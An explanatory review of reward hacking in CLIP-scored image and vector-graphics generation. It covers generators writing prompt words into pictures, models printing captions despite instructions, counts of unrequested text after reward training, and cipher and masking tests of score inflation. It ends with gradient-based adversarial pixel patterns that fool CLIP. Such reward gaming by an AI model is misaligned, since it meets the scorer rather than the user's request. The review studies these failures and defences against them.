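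The two projections make it possible to test where the letters in generated images come from. Materzyńska and colleagues ran VQGAN+CLIP on 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings. They ran it once with plain CLIP and once with each projection, in which case the program maximized

$$\cos(W v_{\text{image}},\,W v_{\text{text}})$$

instead of the cosine between the original vectors. The generator and the optimization scheme stayed the same. The team then ran OCR on the images and counted a detection when a word covered more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

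The detection rate was close to zero with "forget to spell". With "learn to spell", it was 54.92% higher than that, and 25.43% higher than with plain CLIP. These appear to be percentage points, which would mean the program wrote detectable letters in roughly 30% of images with plain CLIP and 55% with "learn to spell".

Letters mostly disappeared from VQGAN's images with the "forget to spell" scorer, which could no longer recognize written words, and became more common with the scorer that could do little besides recognize them. This is strong evidence that the scorer's response to spelling, rather than a tendency of VQGAN itself, causes the letters, at least for this generator and for one-word prompts.

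The 30% figure is less reliable than the comparison. Two shared letters are a lenient standard, so many of the detections may be fragments that no one would recognise as the prompt. The near-zero rate for "forget to spell" suggests that the rule rarely detects text in images without lettering, but it could still match unrelated lettering by chance. The size requirement could instead make the figure too low, because it would miss small labels such as CLIPDraw's "Yeti". The researchers looked through the OCR results and found them accurate, but did not report a count by human readers.

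"Forget to spell" didn't remove everything that looks like writing. Many of its images for nonsense prompts still have a text-like texture, which the researchers thought looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. Their detection rule would not count this texture. Some images also contain recognisable letters or even the prompt word. This may be because training removed what distinguishes one Latin string from another but left some of what distinguishes text from other things.

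The OCR rate isn't enough to judge a repair. When the team trained "forget to spell" without the orthogonality term, every image collapsed into the same pattern on a red background, with no prompt words and nothing else from the prompt.

### Language models that print the whole prompt

VQGAN and CLIPDraw have to build letters out of texture or strokes. A language model that draws in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) can write words much more easily. SVG code lists a picture's shapes, lines and colours for a separate program to render, and its text element prints any string in a standard font.

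In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called RLRF to train language models to write vector graphics code. For written prompts, they trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on about 16,000 captions without example drawings. The model wrote 16 programs for each caption, and the group-based method GRPO compared them by the rewards their rendered pictures received.

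Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model learned to use the text element to print the exact prompt onto the picture. They call this common and say it raises similarity scores, especially with CLIP-based rewards. They don't report how often it happened or how much it added to the score.

They made two changes to stop it. Before rendering, a script deletes text elements and any related commands that show the prompt. They also added a vision-language judge, based on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, to the reward. They did not test the two changes separately, so it isn't clear whether the judge was needed once the text was deleted.

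The paper is also inconsistent about the final reward. Another passage says the reward for drawing from captions came only from a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which outputs yes or no for questions such as whether the drawing resembles the description. The published results therefore can't show what happens when a model trains on CLIP similarity with text elements removed.

Rodriguez and colleagues had a second reason to prefer a judge: they found CLIP rewards too weak for SVG. They explain that drawings made of flat shapes look very different from the natural images CLIP was trained on. If so, printing the prompt would be an especially effective way to raise the reward, because CLIP can read printed words well but would reward better drawing only slightly.

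Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, had much more success with this kind of reward. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write SVG, using cosine similarity from SigLIP, a model from Google similar to CLIP, as the main reward. On a test of whether drawings show the right objects with the right colours, positions and numbers, the model's score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. Rewards from CLIP itself also worked. On a measure based on questions about what the picture shows, the model scored 0.325 before training, 0.571 after training with the larger CLIP model they tried, and 0.596 with SigLIP. CLIP-style similarity can therefore teach a model to draw in SVG, at least when the model can't print text.

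Chen and colleagues blocked that option because a model can game CLIP rewards by writing the caption into the picture word for word. The reward is zero if the code contains any of SVG's three text tags. They also removed drawings related to letters, Chinese characters and other text from the training data, and excluded prompts with words such as "logo", "sign" and "label" from one of their test sets. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they don't say how often the model tried to print text.

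Printing the prompt doesn't change the reward if a script deletes the text, but it loses the model the reward for the whole drawing if any text sets the reward to zero. Neither rule stops a model from drawing letters out of lines and curves, though neither paper mentions a model doing so.

### When writing is the cheapest route

A generator doesn't always turn to writing when writing would raise its score. A standard result from reinforcement learning helps to show what this depends on. Rodriguez and colleagues state the usual objective, which is to maximize the average reward R minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model p<sub>0</sub>:

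$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[R(x,c)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)$$

Here c is the prompt, x is a picture, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new model p has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximizes this makes each picture more or less likely according to its reward:

$$p^{*}(x\mid c)\propto p_0(x\mid c)\,e^{R(x,c)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that every picture without the prompt word has a twin that includes it, and that the twin's reward is higher by Δ. Then training changes the odds of writing as follows:

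$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model writes the word in one picture out of 1,000, and Δ is 0.035, the amount that matching words contributed to the cosine similarity in Lin and colleagues' text-erasing experiment on web images. The trained model would then write the word in about 3% of pictures with β = 0.01 and about 52% with β = 0.005. Real training runs stop before they reach this optimum, and many rescale the rewards, so these numbers only illustrate how sharply the behaviour can change.

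**How easily the generator can spell** determines its odds of writing the prompt into the picture before training. A language model writing SVG can print the prompt with one line of code, but this is harder for image generators that spell badly. When Black and colleagues rewarded a diffusion model for drawing a certain number of animals, it produced text that only loosely resembled the number, though this was enough to fool their vision-language judge. If a generator never writes, its odds are zero, and training doesn't change them in this formula.

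Gradient ascent on a single image doesn't have this limit, which is how CLIPDraw could arrive at letters from random strokes.

**Whether the prompt has a clear visual meaning** affects Δ because it determines how much the generator can gain by drawing instead. Materzyńska and colleagues found that VQGAN+CLIP was more likely to write when the prompt was a nonsense string. They suggest this is because such a string doesn't look like anything. However, the images for "peas" and "police" still contained letters, even though both words are easy to picture. Abstract prompts don't always lead to writing, and for "Happiness", CLIPDraw drew smiling faces and fireworks.

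The generator's skill matters too. Before training, Chen and colleagues' model could barely draw, so a printed caption might have scored higher than any other image it could produce.

How strongly the process optimizes the score corresponds to 1/β. Rodriguez and colleagues set β to zero, so nothing in the objective discouraged the model from printing the prompt after it learned to raise the score that way.

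Picking the best of several samples is a much weaker form of optimization. If one picture in 1,000 contains the word, a set of nine has about a 1% chance of including such a picture, and a set of 512, the number OpenAI used for DALL-E, has about a 40% chance. Reinforcement learning can optimize much further. Chen and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an early version of their model would need between one million and 100 million samples for its best drawing to match the similarity scores of later versions. Their ban on text applied throughout, so the estimate is about optimization in general rather than writing.

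Whether a generator writes the prompt into the picture also depends on the rest of the reward, because another part may be easier to exploit. In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to draw in SVG with a weighted mix of CLIP similarity, an aesthetic score and HPS, the human preference scorer. The model covered its icons with dense, overlapping strokes rather than writing, and its code grew from an average of about 300 tokens to 6,300. The aesthetic score for icons rose from 4.4 to 6.2, while CLIP similarity fell from 0.266 to 0.232. The aesthetic scorer doesn't use the prompt, so writing it into the picture has no obvious advantage for that score.

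The same study found that the model wrote words from the prompt into its drawings under a reward that didn't use CLIP similarity. In their main method, Ran and colleagues have a language model write six criteria for each prompt. A vision-language judge scores the picture from 0 to 1 on each, and the weighted average is the reward. They also tried a stricter version, with five criteria that focused on structure and ignored style, plus a sixth that penalized text hinting at the prompt. With this version, the model increasingly put readable words into its drawings, such as the requested object's name as a stylized label. A separate judge rated overall quality at 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.693 for the main method and 0.432 before training. Like the other SVG studies, this one doesn't report how many drawings were affected.

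The model wrote words despite an explicit penalty. Because the reward was an average, higher scores on the other criteria could offset that penalty. If all six criteria had equal weight, failing the text criterion completely would lower the reward by a sixth of its maximum. The total would still rise if the label raised each of the other five scores by more than 0.2. Chen and colleagues' rule prevents this offset because it multiplies the whole reward by zero.

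## How often do current image models write words nobody asked for?

Before reward training, two widely used image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-Medium) and FLUX.1-dev, rarely write words nobody asked for. When a prompt gave no reason to expect text, they copied words from it into fewer than 1 in 200 images. Versions that combine several reward-trained skills did so about 3 to 10 times as often, though still in less than 5% of images. Wang and colleagues made these counts while developing StepX-OPD, their four-step student model.

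### Counting copied words

The researchers took the 2,048 test prompts that accompany PickScore and sorted them by whether a faithful picture would contain text, judging only from the wording of the prompt:

- 1,633 prompts give no reason to expect text
- 128 name an object that carries text
- 193 describe a scene where text is common
- 94 say what text should appear

Each model generated three images per prompt from different random seeds, and OCR software read the text in all of them. An image counts as copying the prompt if its text contains two neighbouring content words or any six consecutive characters from the prompt.

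Most of the tested models are students of several reward-trained teachers. Some follow the recipe in *Flow-OPD*, and others follow the one in *DiffusionOPD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). All the models took 40 steps per image except StepX-OPD, which took four. The table gives the share of images in the first group that contain any text, then the share of images in each group that contain copied words.

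| Model | Any text, none expected | Copied, none expected | Copied, object with text | Copied, scene with text | Copied, text requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | 3.4% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.3% | 44.7% |
| SD3.5-Medium, Flow-OPD | 4.9% | 1.3% | 20.1% | 1.9% | 55.0% |
| SD3.5-Medium, DiffusionOPD | 14.3% | 4.4% | 46.4% | 7.6% | 56.4% |
| StepX-OPD | 6.2% | 1.9% | 19.0% | 2.9% | 50.0% |
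| FLUX.1-dev | 3.6% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 40.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-OPD | 5.6% | 1.1% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 46.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionOPD | 5.4% | 0.9% | 16.4% | 4.3% | 47.2% |

Of the 4,899 images where no text was expected, 21 from the original SD3.5-Medium contained copied words, compared with 218 from its DiffusionOPD version. On FLUX.1-dev, the number rose from 8 to 44 with DiffusionOPD and to 54 with Flow-OPD. At three images per prompt, the 218 images came from at least 73 prompts, so a few odd prompts can't explain the largest increase.

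Two changes contributed to that increase. DiffusionOPD put text of some kind into about four times as many images as the original model did. Of its images with text, 31% contained words copied from the prompt, up from 13% for the original model.

Better spelling may account for part of the second change. The OCR software also supplied the training reward for legible text, so the trained models had learned to write text it could read. If the original model misspelled a prompt word, the rule might not count it. The rule also misses a lone short word such as "devil", and it would count "fighting" as copied from a prompt that mentions "lighting".

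The "none expected" group also includes prompts where some writing would be easier to excuse, because they name an existing entity or describe an object that can carry text. Wang and colleagues excluded these to make a stricter selection of 789 prompts. Only 20 of StepX-OPD's 94 copying images came from this selection, a rate of 0.8%, compared with 2.9% for the rest of the group.

### Scenes to draw or lines to print

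In a separate test, the researchers wrote 100 prompts that sound like slogans or titles and 100 that describe scenes with nothing to write on. Six models, all limited to four steps, generated four images for each prompt.

When prompted with the slogans, the original SD3.5-Medium, compressed to four steps, copied words into 17% of its images. The compressed Flow-OPD and DiffusionOPD models did so in 68% and 78% of theirs, and StepX-OPD in 82%. When prompted with the descriptions, none of the six models copied any words, across 2,400 images in total.

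Much of the unrequested writing therefore seems to depend on how a model interprets an ambiguous prompt. "The dawn of a new day", one of the PickScore prompts for which DiffusionOPD wrote words into the picture, could be a scene to draw or a line to print on a poster. The original model usually draws a scene for such prompts, while the trained students usually print the words. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the user wanted, and the study included no user survey. The pattern fits the earlier finding that VQGAN+CLIP wrote words more often when a prompt had no clear visual meaning.

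DiffusionOPD also wrote words for two prompts that clearly describe a picture, "Pulsing aqua energy in a capsule" and "The devil using a heat press". A capsule can carry a label, and a heat press prints designs on fabric. The descriptive prompts in the separate test, which produced no unrequested words, included no surface like these where text might appear.

The slogan test also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that StepX-OPD reduces copying. They base the claim on a comparison in which StepX-OPD copied words in 94 images and DiffusionOPD in 218, but DiffusionOPD took 40 steps in that comparison. On slogans, where both took four steps, StepX-OPD copied slightly more often. The lower count may therefore come from using fewer steps rather than from the new training method.

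A variant of StepX-OPD had a clearer effect. Normally the student learns from the direction in which its teacher would change the picture at a single moment. With only four steps, each step covers a long stretch of the drawing process, so one moment represents it poorly. The variant averages the teacher's directions over a short run that continues to the finished picture. This lowered copying on slogans from 82% to 61%. On the PickScore prompts with no text expected, the count fell only from 94 to 84, which could easily be chance. It also fell in two other set-ups, from 101 to 87 and from 71 to 70.

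### Which reward is responsible?

The copying could have come from any of the teachers' rewards. Both recipes have one teacher for object composition, checked by the GenEval test, and one for requested text, checked by OCR. They differ in their rewards for human preference. *Flow-OPD* uses one teacher trained on PickScore and another trained on a mix of PickScore and DeQA, a measure of image quality. Li and colleagues, whose version of SD3.5-Medium copied most, trained their preference teacher on equal parts of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, which is plain CLIP similarity.

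The OCR reward is a likely cause of unrequested words. It compares the text in an image with the text the prompt requested, so it teaches a model to write text but not when to leave it out. A student model could then write text even when the prompt requests none, especially if the prompt reads like a slogan.

**The preference reward** is also a plausible cause. The students learn from different teachers depending on the prompt's source, and prompts from PickScore's collection go to the preference teacher. The copying test used prompts of this kind. If the students had imitated only the teacher assigned to each kind of prompt, the copied words would have come from the preference teacher. But all the teachers shape the same network, so writing learned from the OCR teacher can also appear on these prompts.

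Wang and colleagues came close to isolating the teachers' effect by training two four-step students from the same type of starting model, one with the DiffusionOPD teachers and one with the Flow-OPD teachers. The first student copied words in 101 of the 4,899 images and the second in 71. Both sets of teachers include one for text rendering, so the difference may come from the preference teachers, perhaps from CLIPScore. However, the two sets also came from different training methods, and chance alone would sometimes produce a gap this large.

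Reward training may not fully explain the unrequested text. The researchers also tested a version of SD3.5-Medium with supervised fine-tuning for GenEval, which learned from example images instead of a reward. It put text into 283 of the 4,899 images, up from 166, and copied words in 40, up from 21. But the example images could have come from a reward-trained model, which might have passed the behaviour on through them.

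The natural way to separate these causes is to compare models trained on one reward at a time. Wang and colleagues included four such models for this purpose, but they don't name a reward as the cause in their discussion. Their example images from these models are weak evidence because they chose the 14 prompts from those on which DiffusionOPD had copied words, which makes DiffusionOPD look worse relative to the other models than it would on a random sample. We also can't tell from a model trained only on PickScore what CLIPScore contributed to DiffusionOPD.

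To check whether PickScore rewards the copied words, the researchers plotted the share of images with copied words against the average PickScore of the same three images for each prompt in the stricter selection. A correlation could mean that writing raises the score, or that prompts that invite writing score differently for other reasons. Comparing images of the same prompt with and without the words would avoid this problem.

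A model can average a high PickScore without much copying. The DiffusionOPD version of FLUX.1-dev averaged 23.6 on PickScore's own scale and copied words in 44 images, while the SD3.5-Medium version averaged 23.7 and copied words in 218.

### Unrequested text in other models

Image models wrote unrequested text even before developers commonly trained them on rewards. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A photo of a human" and found prominent text in 23.7% of the images, sometimes with no person at all. They then steered the generator away from such images with small networks trained on about 600 human labels, which lowered the rate to 1.24%.

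The 23.7% comes from a single prompt that the researchers used to demonstrate their method, so it isn't a general rate for that model. It also counts any prominent text, whether or not the words came from the prompt. Comparing it with the 3.4% for SD3.5-Medium, which covers 1,633 prompts, would therefore be a poor way to judge how much image models have improved.

Commercial models vary widely. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TangPoetryBench*, asked four of them to illustrate 320 classical Chinese poems in the style of a traditional painting. The prompt contained the full poem and told the model not to render any text. Even so, 119 of the 1,280 images (9.3%) contained either lines from the poem or unrelated or made-up characters:

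| Model | Text from the poem | Unrelated or fake characters | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-image-1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Google Nano Banana Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.6% |
| ByteDance Seedream 4.5 | 36 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Midjourney V7 | 2 | 71 | 22.8% |

Only the poem's own text is comparable to the copying Wang and colleagues counted. Seedream copied the poem's text in 11% of its images, despite the explicit ban. The style may have encouraged this, since traditional Chinese paintings often include a written poem. These figures also can't serve as a baseline for models without reward training, because commercial products may well have been trained that way.

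*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also reports unrequested text after reward training, with a preference scorer that isn't a fine-tuned CLIP model. The scorer is a vision-language model that learned from about five million human votes. Ban, Hsu and colleagues combined it with checklists of what each picture should and shouldn't contain to train the image model FLUX.2-dev. They examined 205 of the trained model's failures and found two recurring problems. One was garbled or unrequested text, such as nonsense strings on a napkin, and the other was a photographic look when the prompt had requested an illustration. They don't report how many of the 205 images had text problems.

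Nonsense on a napkin differs from a copied prompt because it contains no words for a scorer to match to the prompt. FLUX.2 was also prone to writing nonsense before this training. Its developer's official instructions for rewriting prompts are to specify the text on signs, labels and screens, because otherwise "the model generates gibberish". The audit therefore doesn't show how much the rewards added to the problem.

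Ban and colleagues responded with an automatic check for garbled, misspelled, meaningless or needlessly repeated text. A single, correctly spelled copied word would pass that check even if nobody had asked for it.

Reward training doesn't always make a model add noticeable writing. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking when they trained another image model, Ideogram 4, although the reward included an OCR score for requested text. Hong and colleagues studied several kinds of reward and found that all of them failed to penalize distorted image structures, but they don't list unrequested text among the failures.

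## How much of a CLIP score can come from copied text?

Researchers can measure how much copied words raise a model's score by changing the words in an image, leaving everything else alone and scoring it again. Counting the words only shows how often the model writes them. When one team made the text in scientific diagrams unreadable, diagrams drawn by people lost about half their score, and diagrams by GPT-4o lost more. Another team painted over the text in web images before using CLIP to select training data, and models trained on the selected data recognised objects better.

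### Captions copied into scientific figures

The work on diagrams began when two CLIP-based scores ranked different models first. Belouadi, Lauscher and Eger (2023), in *AutomaTikZ*, trained language models to draw figures from captions by writing TikZ, a drawing code common in scientific papers. On a test set of 1,000 figures made by people, GPT-4 reached an average CLIPScore of 29.1, Claude 2 reached 27.8, and CLiMA, the team's best model that worked from captions alone, reached 27.0. But when CLIP compared each drawing with the original figure instead of the caption, CLiMA came first with 81.0, followed by GPT-4 with 78.6 and Claude 2 with 75.6.

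The researchers found in the drawings that GPT-4 and Claude 2 tended to print the caption in the figure, even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid this default behavior. Neither model is known to have been trained on CLIPScore, so they probably didn't learn to do this to raise the score, but a reward based on CLIPScore would reinforce it.

The team measured copying by counting how many word sequences from each caption also appeared in the drawing's code. GPT-4 and Claude 2 copied more than 10% of single words, and CLiMA copied about 6.5%. Longer sequences are better evidence of copying, because the code may need a single caption word, such as "circle", to draw the shape. For sequences longer than five words, CLiMA and the human authors copied almost nothing, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 still copied some.

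GPT-4's figures did less well with human raters than on CLIPScore, but not consistently. Four expert raters compared figures for 100 captions. GPT-4's most common rating for fit to the caption was lower than CLiMA's, but its average was slightly higher. In 75% of the cases where raters chose GPT-4's figure as the best, it contained more text copied from the caption than the figure they ranked worst. Belouadi and colleagues see this as a slight human bias towards images of text. However, GPT-4 copied more than the other models in general, so its figures would often have contained more copied text than the worst ones even if the raters had ignored the text.

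### The cipher test

*TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) tested directly how much the words contribute by applying ROT13 to every visible string in the generated figures and recomputing CLIPScore. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so "Encoder" becomes "Rapbqre". The shapes, the label positions and the number of letters in each label stay the same, but the labels' text no longer matches the caption.

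The retained share is the new score divided by the original. GPT-4o's score fell from 31.79 to 13.32, so its retained share is 41.9%. If a figure scores well because its shapes fit the caption, the cipher should barely change its score. A low share therefore suggests that the score depended on words shared with the caption.

| Source of the figures | Original score | Score after ROT13 | Retained share |
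|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | not given | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2, built on a language model | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned and given the caption as text | 15.7 | 8.7 | 55.6% |
| IDEFICS 3 (8B) | 14.3 | 4.9 | 33.9% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned | 10.7 | 6.5 | 60.9% |
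| TikZero, trained with squared error | 10.6 | 8.2 | 77.8% |
| TikZero, trained with cosine distance | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| AutomaTikZ (the earlier CLiMA) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75.0% |
| AutomaTikZ v2, built on a vision-language model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 36.6% |

TikZero retains a large share because the part that writes the code never receives the caption's words. An adapter turns the caption into vectors like those an image encoder would produce for a matching figure, and a network trained to redraw images as TikZ code works from those vectors. Giving this network the caption as text too raised the score by 5.0 points over the fine-tuned version without it. After the cipher, the gain was only 2.2 points, so more than half of the improvement depended on readable words.

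Copied text also explains most of the difference between TikZero and AutomaTikZ v2, which the team built from the same data source. AutomaTikZ v2 leads the cosine version of TikZero by 5.7 points on the original figures. After the cipher, it leads by only 0.8 points and falls slightly behind the squared-error version.

GPT-4o lost 18.5 points, more than any other model, but it still had the highest score after the cipher, so copied text may have inflated its lead but was not the only reason for it. People also preferred GPT-4o's figures, rating their fit to the caption at 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.03 for TikZero+, −0.18 for AutomaTikZ v2 and −0.25 for the cosine version of TikZero.

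### Reading the retained share

A figure can lose score in the cipher test even when its text is appropriate. A diagram of an encoder should probably have a box labelled "encoder", and the cipher removes the credit for that label just as it does for a pasted caption. The human-made figures provide a baseline for this loss. GPT-4o's share is nine points below theirs, which suggests extra copying, but the three-point difference for TikZero+ could reflect a different mix of labels.

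The cipher may also exaggerate the contribution of words, because a nonsense label such as "Rapbqre" could lower the score further than a blank label would. Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP can match many nonsense strings to their spelling, so a ciphered label could pull the image's vector towards that of an irrelevant string. If diagrams with nonsense labels were rare in the scorer's training data, its scores for them might also be unpredictable. Scoring the same figures with blank labels, and again with unrelated real words, would help separate these effects.

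A percentage also depends on where the scale has its zero, which these encoders' training doesn't fix. Adding 20 points to every score in the table would leave the differences between scores unchanged but raise GPT-4o's share from 42% to 64%. *TikZero* computes CLIPScore with SigLIP, whose scores can be much lower than CLIP's. The model called CLiMA in 2023 scored 27.0 then and 4.0 in *TikZero*, although the test figures also changed.

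The 50.8% for human figures therefore doesn't mean that words provide half of any CLIP score. When Lin and colleagues erased the matching words from web images, the images kept 89% of their average cosine similarity. But their scorer, images and edit were all different, so the two percentages are weak evidence of whether diagrams depend on text more than photographs do.

Copied text may not be CLIPScore's only problem with diagrams. Greisinger and Eger (2026), in *TikZilla*, found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between CLIPScore and human ratings of scientific figures, where 1 is perfect agreement. A score that compared each drawing with the original figure reached 0.71. One of their small models also got a slightly higher CLIPScore than GPT-5, although people rated GPT-5's figures 4.18 out of 5 for fit to the description and the small model's 3.40. These results don't show how much of the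 disagreement comes from copied text.

### Hiding the text in web images

The cipher test is easy to run on figures written as code, because a program can replace the strings. Web images are made of pixels, so Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) painted over the text instead in *T-MARS*. They wanted to choose better training data for CLIP-style models, and suspected that the usual filter, a minimum CLIP score, kept too many images that matched their captions only through text.

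They first sorted 500 random image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In about 40% of the pairs, the image contained text related to the caption, and in 20.7% that text was the only part of the image related to the caption. Many of these were book covers. With 500 pairs, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Their method, T-MARS, uses software that finds text without reading it, and fills each text area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores the masked image m(x) against its original caption c. In the main experiments, the researchers kept a pair if

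$$\cos\big(f(m(x)),\,g(c)\big)\ \ge\ \text{the median for all pairs}$$

where f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders. They trained new models on the original images of the pairs they kept, with the text still visible. The rule depends on the score after masking, not on how far the score fell. It can therefore also remove an image that had no text and never scored well.

The hand-sorted pairs show what the rule keeps:

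| What matches the caption | Share of LAION sample | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, no text in the image | 46.7% | 67% |
| Picture, with unrelated text | 9.8% | 71% |
| Both picture and text | 19.1% | 48% |
| Text only | 20.7% | 7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% | 29% |

T-MARS removes nearly all the text-only pairs, but it also removes a third of the pictures without text and half of those where picture and text both match. Some may be lost because CLIP recognises the picture less readily than its label. Others may be lost because the masking covers part of an object or leaves patches that CLIP handles poorly. Erasing unrelated areas hardly changed the scores in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but their software filled the gaps more carefully than T-MARS does with a flat colour, so T-MARS may distort the scores more.

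Even so, the selection worked much better than the plain CLIP score. From 64 million LAION pairs, Maini and colleagues trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on different selections, using the same amount of training each time:

| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 26.3% |
| Half with the highest plain CLIP scores | 25.7% |
| Half with the highest scores after masking | 32.5% |

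Both filters kept half the pairs, so the 6.8-point difference between them comes from which pairs they kept. T-MARS also did better on DataComp, a benchmark for selecting training data, where ImageNet accuracy was 17.6% without filtering, 27.3% with a plain CLIP-score filter and 33.0% with T-MARS. The plain score helped on DataComp, probably because that pool still contained many captions unrelated to their images. LAION's makers had already removed most such pairs with CLIP, so a second round of the same filter had little left to remove.

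A controlled experiment supports the idea that text-only pairs are harmful. The researchers added different kinds of pairs to a training set of captioned ImageNet photos. Writing the right title on an unrelated picture hurt accuracy about as much as giving a picture the wrong caption. When the picture itself matched the caption, the pair helped about equally whether the text on the picture was relevant, irrelevant or absent.

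These accuracy figures measure how useful the selected images were for training, but not how many points their text added to the CLIP score. Lin and colleagues' text-erasing experiment measures that more directly.

### Selection can exploit the score too

LAION's similarity threshold of about 0.28 favours pictures that contain words from their captions, as a CLIP-based reward does, even though no generator was involved in building the dataset. Suppose a picture without such a word has a similarity of 0.25 to its caption, and writing the word in the picture would add 0.035. The similarity would rise to 0.285, enough for the picture to pass.

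Text in an image matters more at a higher CLIP score threshold if few images can reach that threshold without it. This could be why keeping only the top half of LAION by plain CLIP score didn't help, although the accuracy figures alone can't prove it. A CLIP model trained on the selected images may then be used as the next filter or reward.

The same bias can affect other choices based on CLIP scores. A developer using the CLIPScore results in *AutomaTikZ* to choose a model would have picked GPT-4 over CLiMA, partly because GPT-4 copied captions into its images.

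Belouadi and colleagues themselves used CLIPScore to improve short captions in their training data. A vision-language model wrote five descriptions of each figure, and they added the highest-scoring one to the caption. This selection could favour descriptions that quote the figure's labels, even though the figure stays the same.

### Testing reward-trained image models

No published study seems to have applied either test to a diffusion model trained on a CLIP-based reward, including the models in which Wang and colleagues counted copied words. It would be easy to use a cipher to test the vector drawings in which Rodriguez and colleagues found printed prompts, because the drawings' code contains the text as ordinary strings.

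For images made of pixels, masking is more practical. Researchers would need to paint over the copied words, rescore the images with the scorer used in training, and compare the results with scores for the same images with masks of the same size placed elsewhere. The text detector might miss stylized or broken letters that CLIP can still recognize.

Both tests would also miss exploits that don't involve text. If an image's score comes from an adversarial pattern, changing its words leaves the pattern in place. The image could keep nearly all of its score and look less like an exploit than a diagram with accurate labels.

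## How can an image raise its CLIP score without looking more like the prompt?

CLIP computes its score from the exact brightness of every pixel, so it can respond to changes too faint for people to see. An optimizer can exploit this by adding an adversarial feature, which moves the image's vector towards the prompt's vector even though people see no change or only noise.

### Many small changes add up

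A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Let x be this list of numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s(x) be the image's cosine similarity to a fixed prompt. The slope g<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the score rises as the i-th number rises, and together the slopes make up the gradient. For a small change δ,

$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

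Suppose no number may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every number moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The gain is then

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\times 150{,}528\times\overline{|g|}$$

where the last factor is the mean absolute slope. Image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, and a change of one step is practically invisible. With ε = 1/255, the gain is about 590 times the mean absolute slope. A gain of 0.05, which gives odds of about 148 to 1 when CLIP works as a classifier, therefore needs a mean slope of only 0.000085. Each number contributes about a third of a millionth.

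Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because its contributions are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. If all slopes had the same size, noise would typically change the score by only 1/388 as much (388 is the square root of 150,528). So CLIP can be insensitive to ordinary camera noise but very sensitive to an equally faint pattern computed from CLIP's gradient.

The approximation holds only for small changes because the slopes change as the image does, so an optimizer recomputes them after every step.

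In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried this kind of attack on an ordinary image. The altered image looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score.

They found that something similar can happen without a deliberate attack. They used BigGAN, a generator that turns a latent code into a picture, and started from a code that produced a dog. They adjusted the code by gradient ascent to raise the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, in slightly different colours.

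Their remedy, AugCLIP, averages the score over randomly altered copies I′ of the image I:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T,I)=\mathbb{E}_{I'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I)}\big[s_{\text{CLIP}}(T,I')\big]$$

T is the prompt, and π describes the alterations, which recolour, shift or resize the image or cover part of it. With this score, the optimizer turned the dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so it could not have shown which one produced a cat.

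Averaging the slopes across copies of the image helps because many adversarial patterns depend on exact pixel positions. When the image shifts by a few pixels, the slope at a given point may change sign. If the slopes for 32 copies are unrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about 5.7, the square root of 32. Slopes that agree across copies, as they might for the outline of an ear, keep their size. Averaging weakens the adversarial part without removing it, which may be why VQGAN-CLIP's images still had unwanted texture.

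### One image for many prompts

An adversarial feature doesn't have to be specific to one prompt. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that score highly for many prompts at once. For a set of prompts c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>n</sub>, they maximized the lowest of the scores:

$$\max_x\,\min_k\,s(x,c_k)$$

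This prevents the optimizer from doing very well on a few prompts and neglecting the rest.

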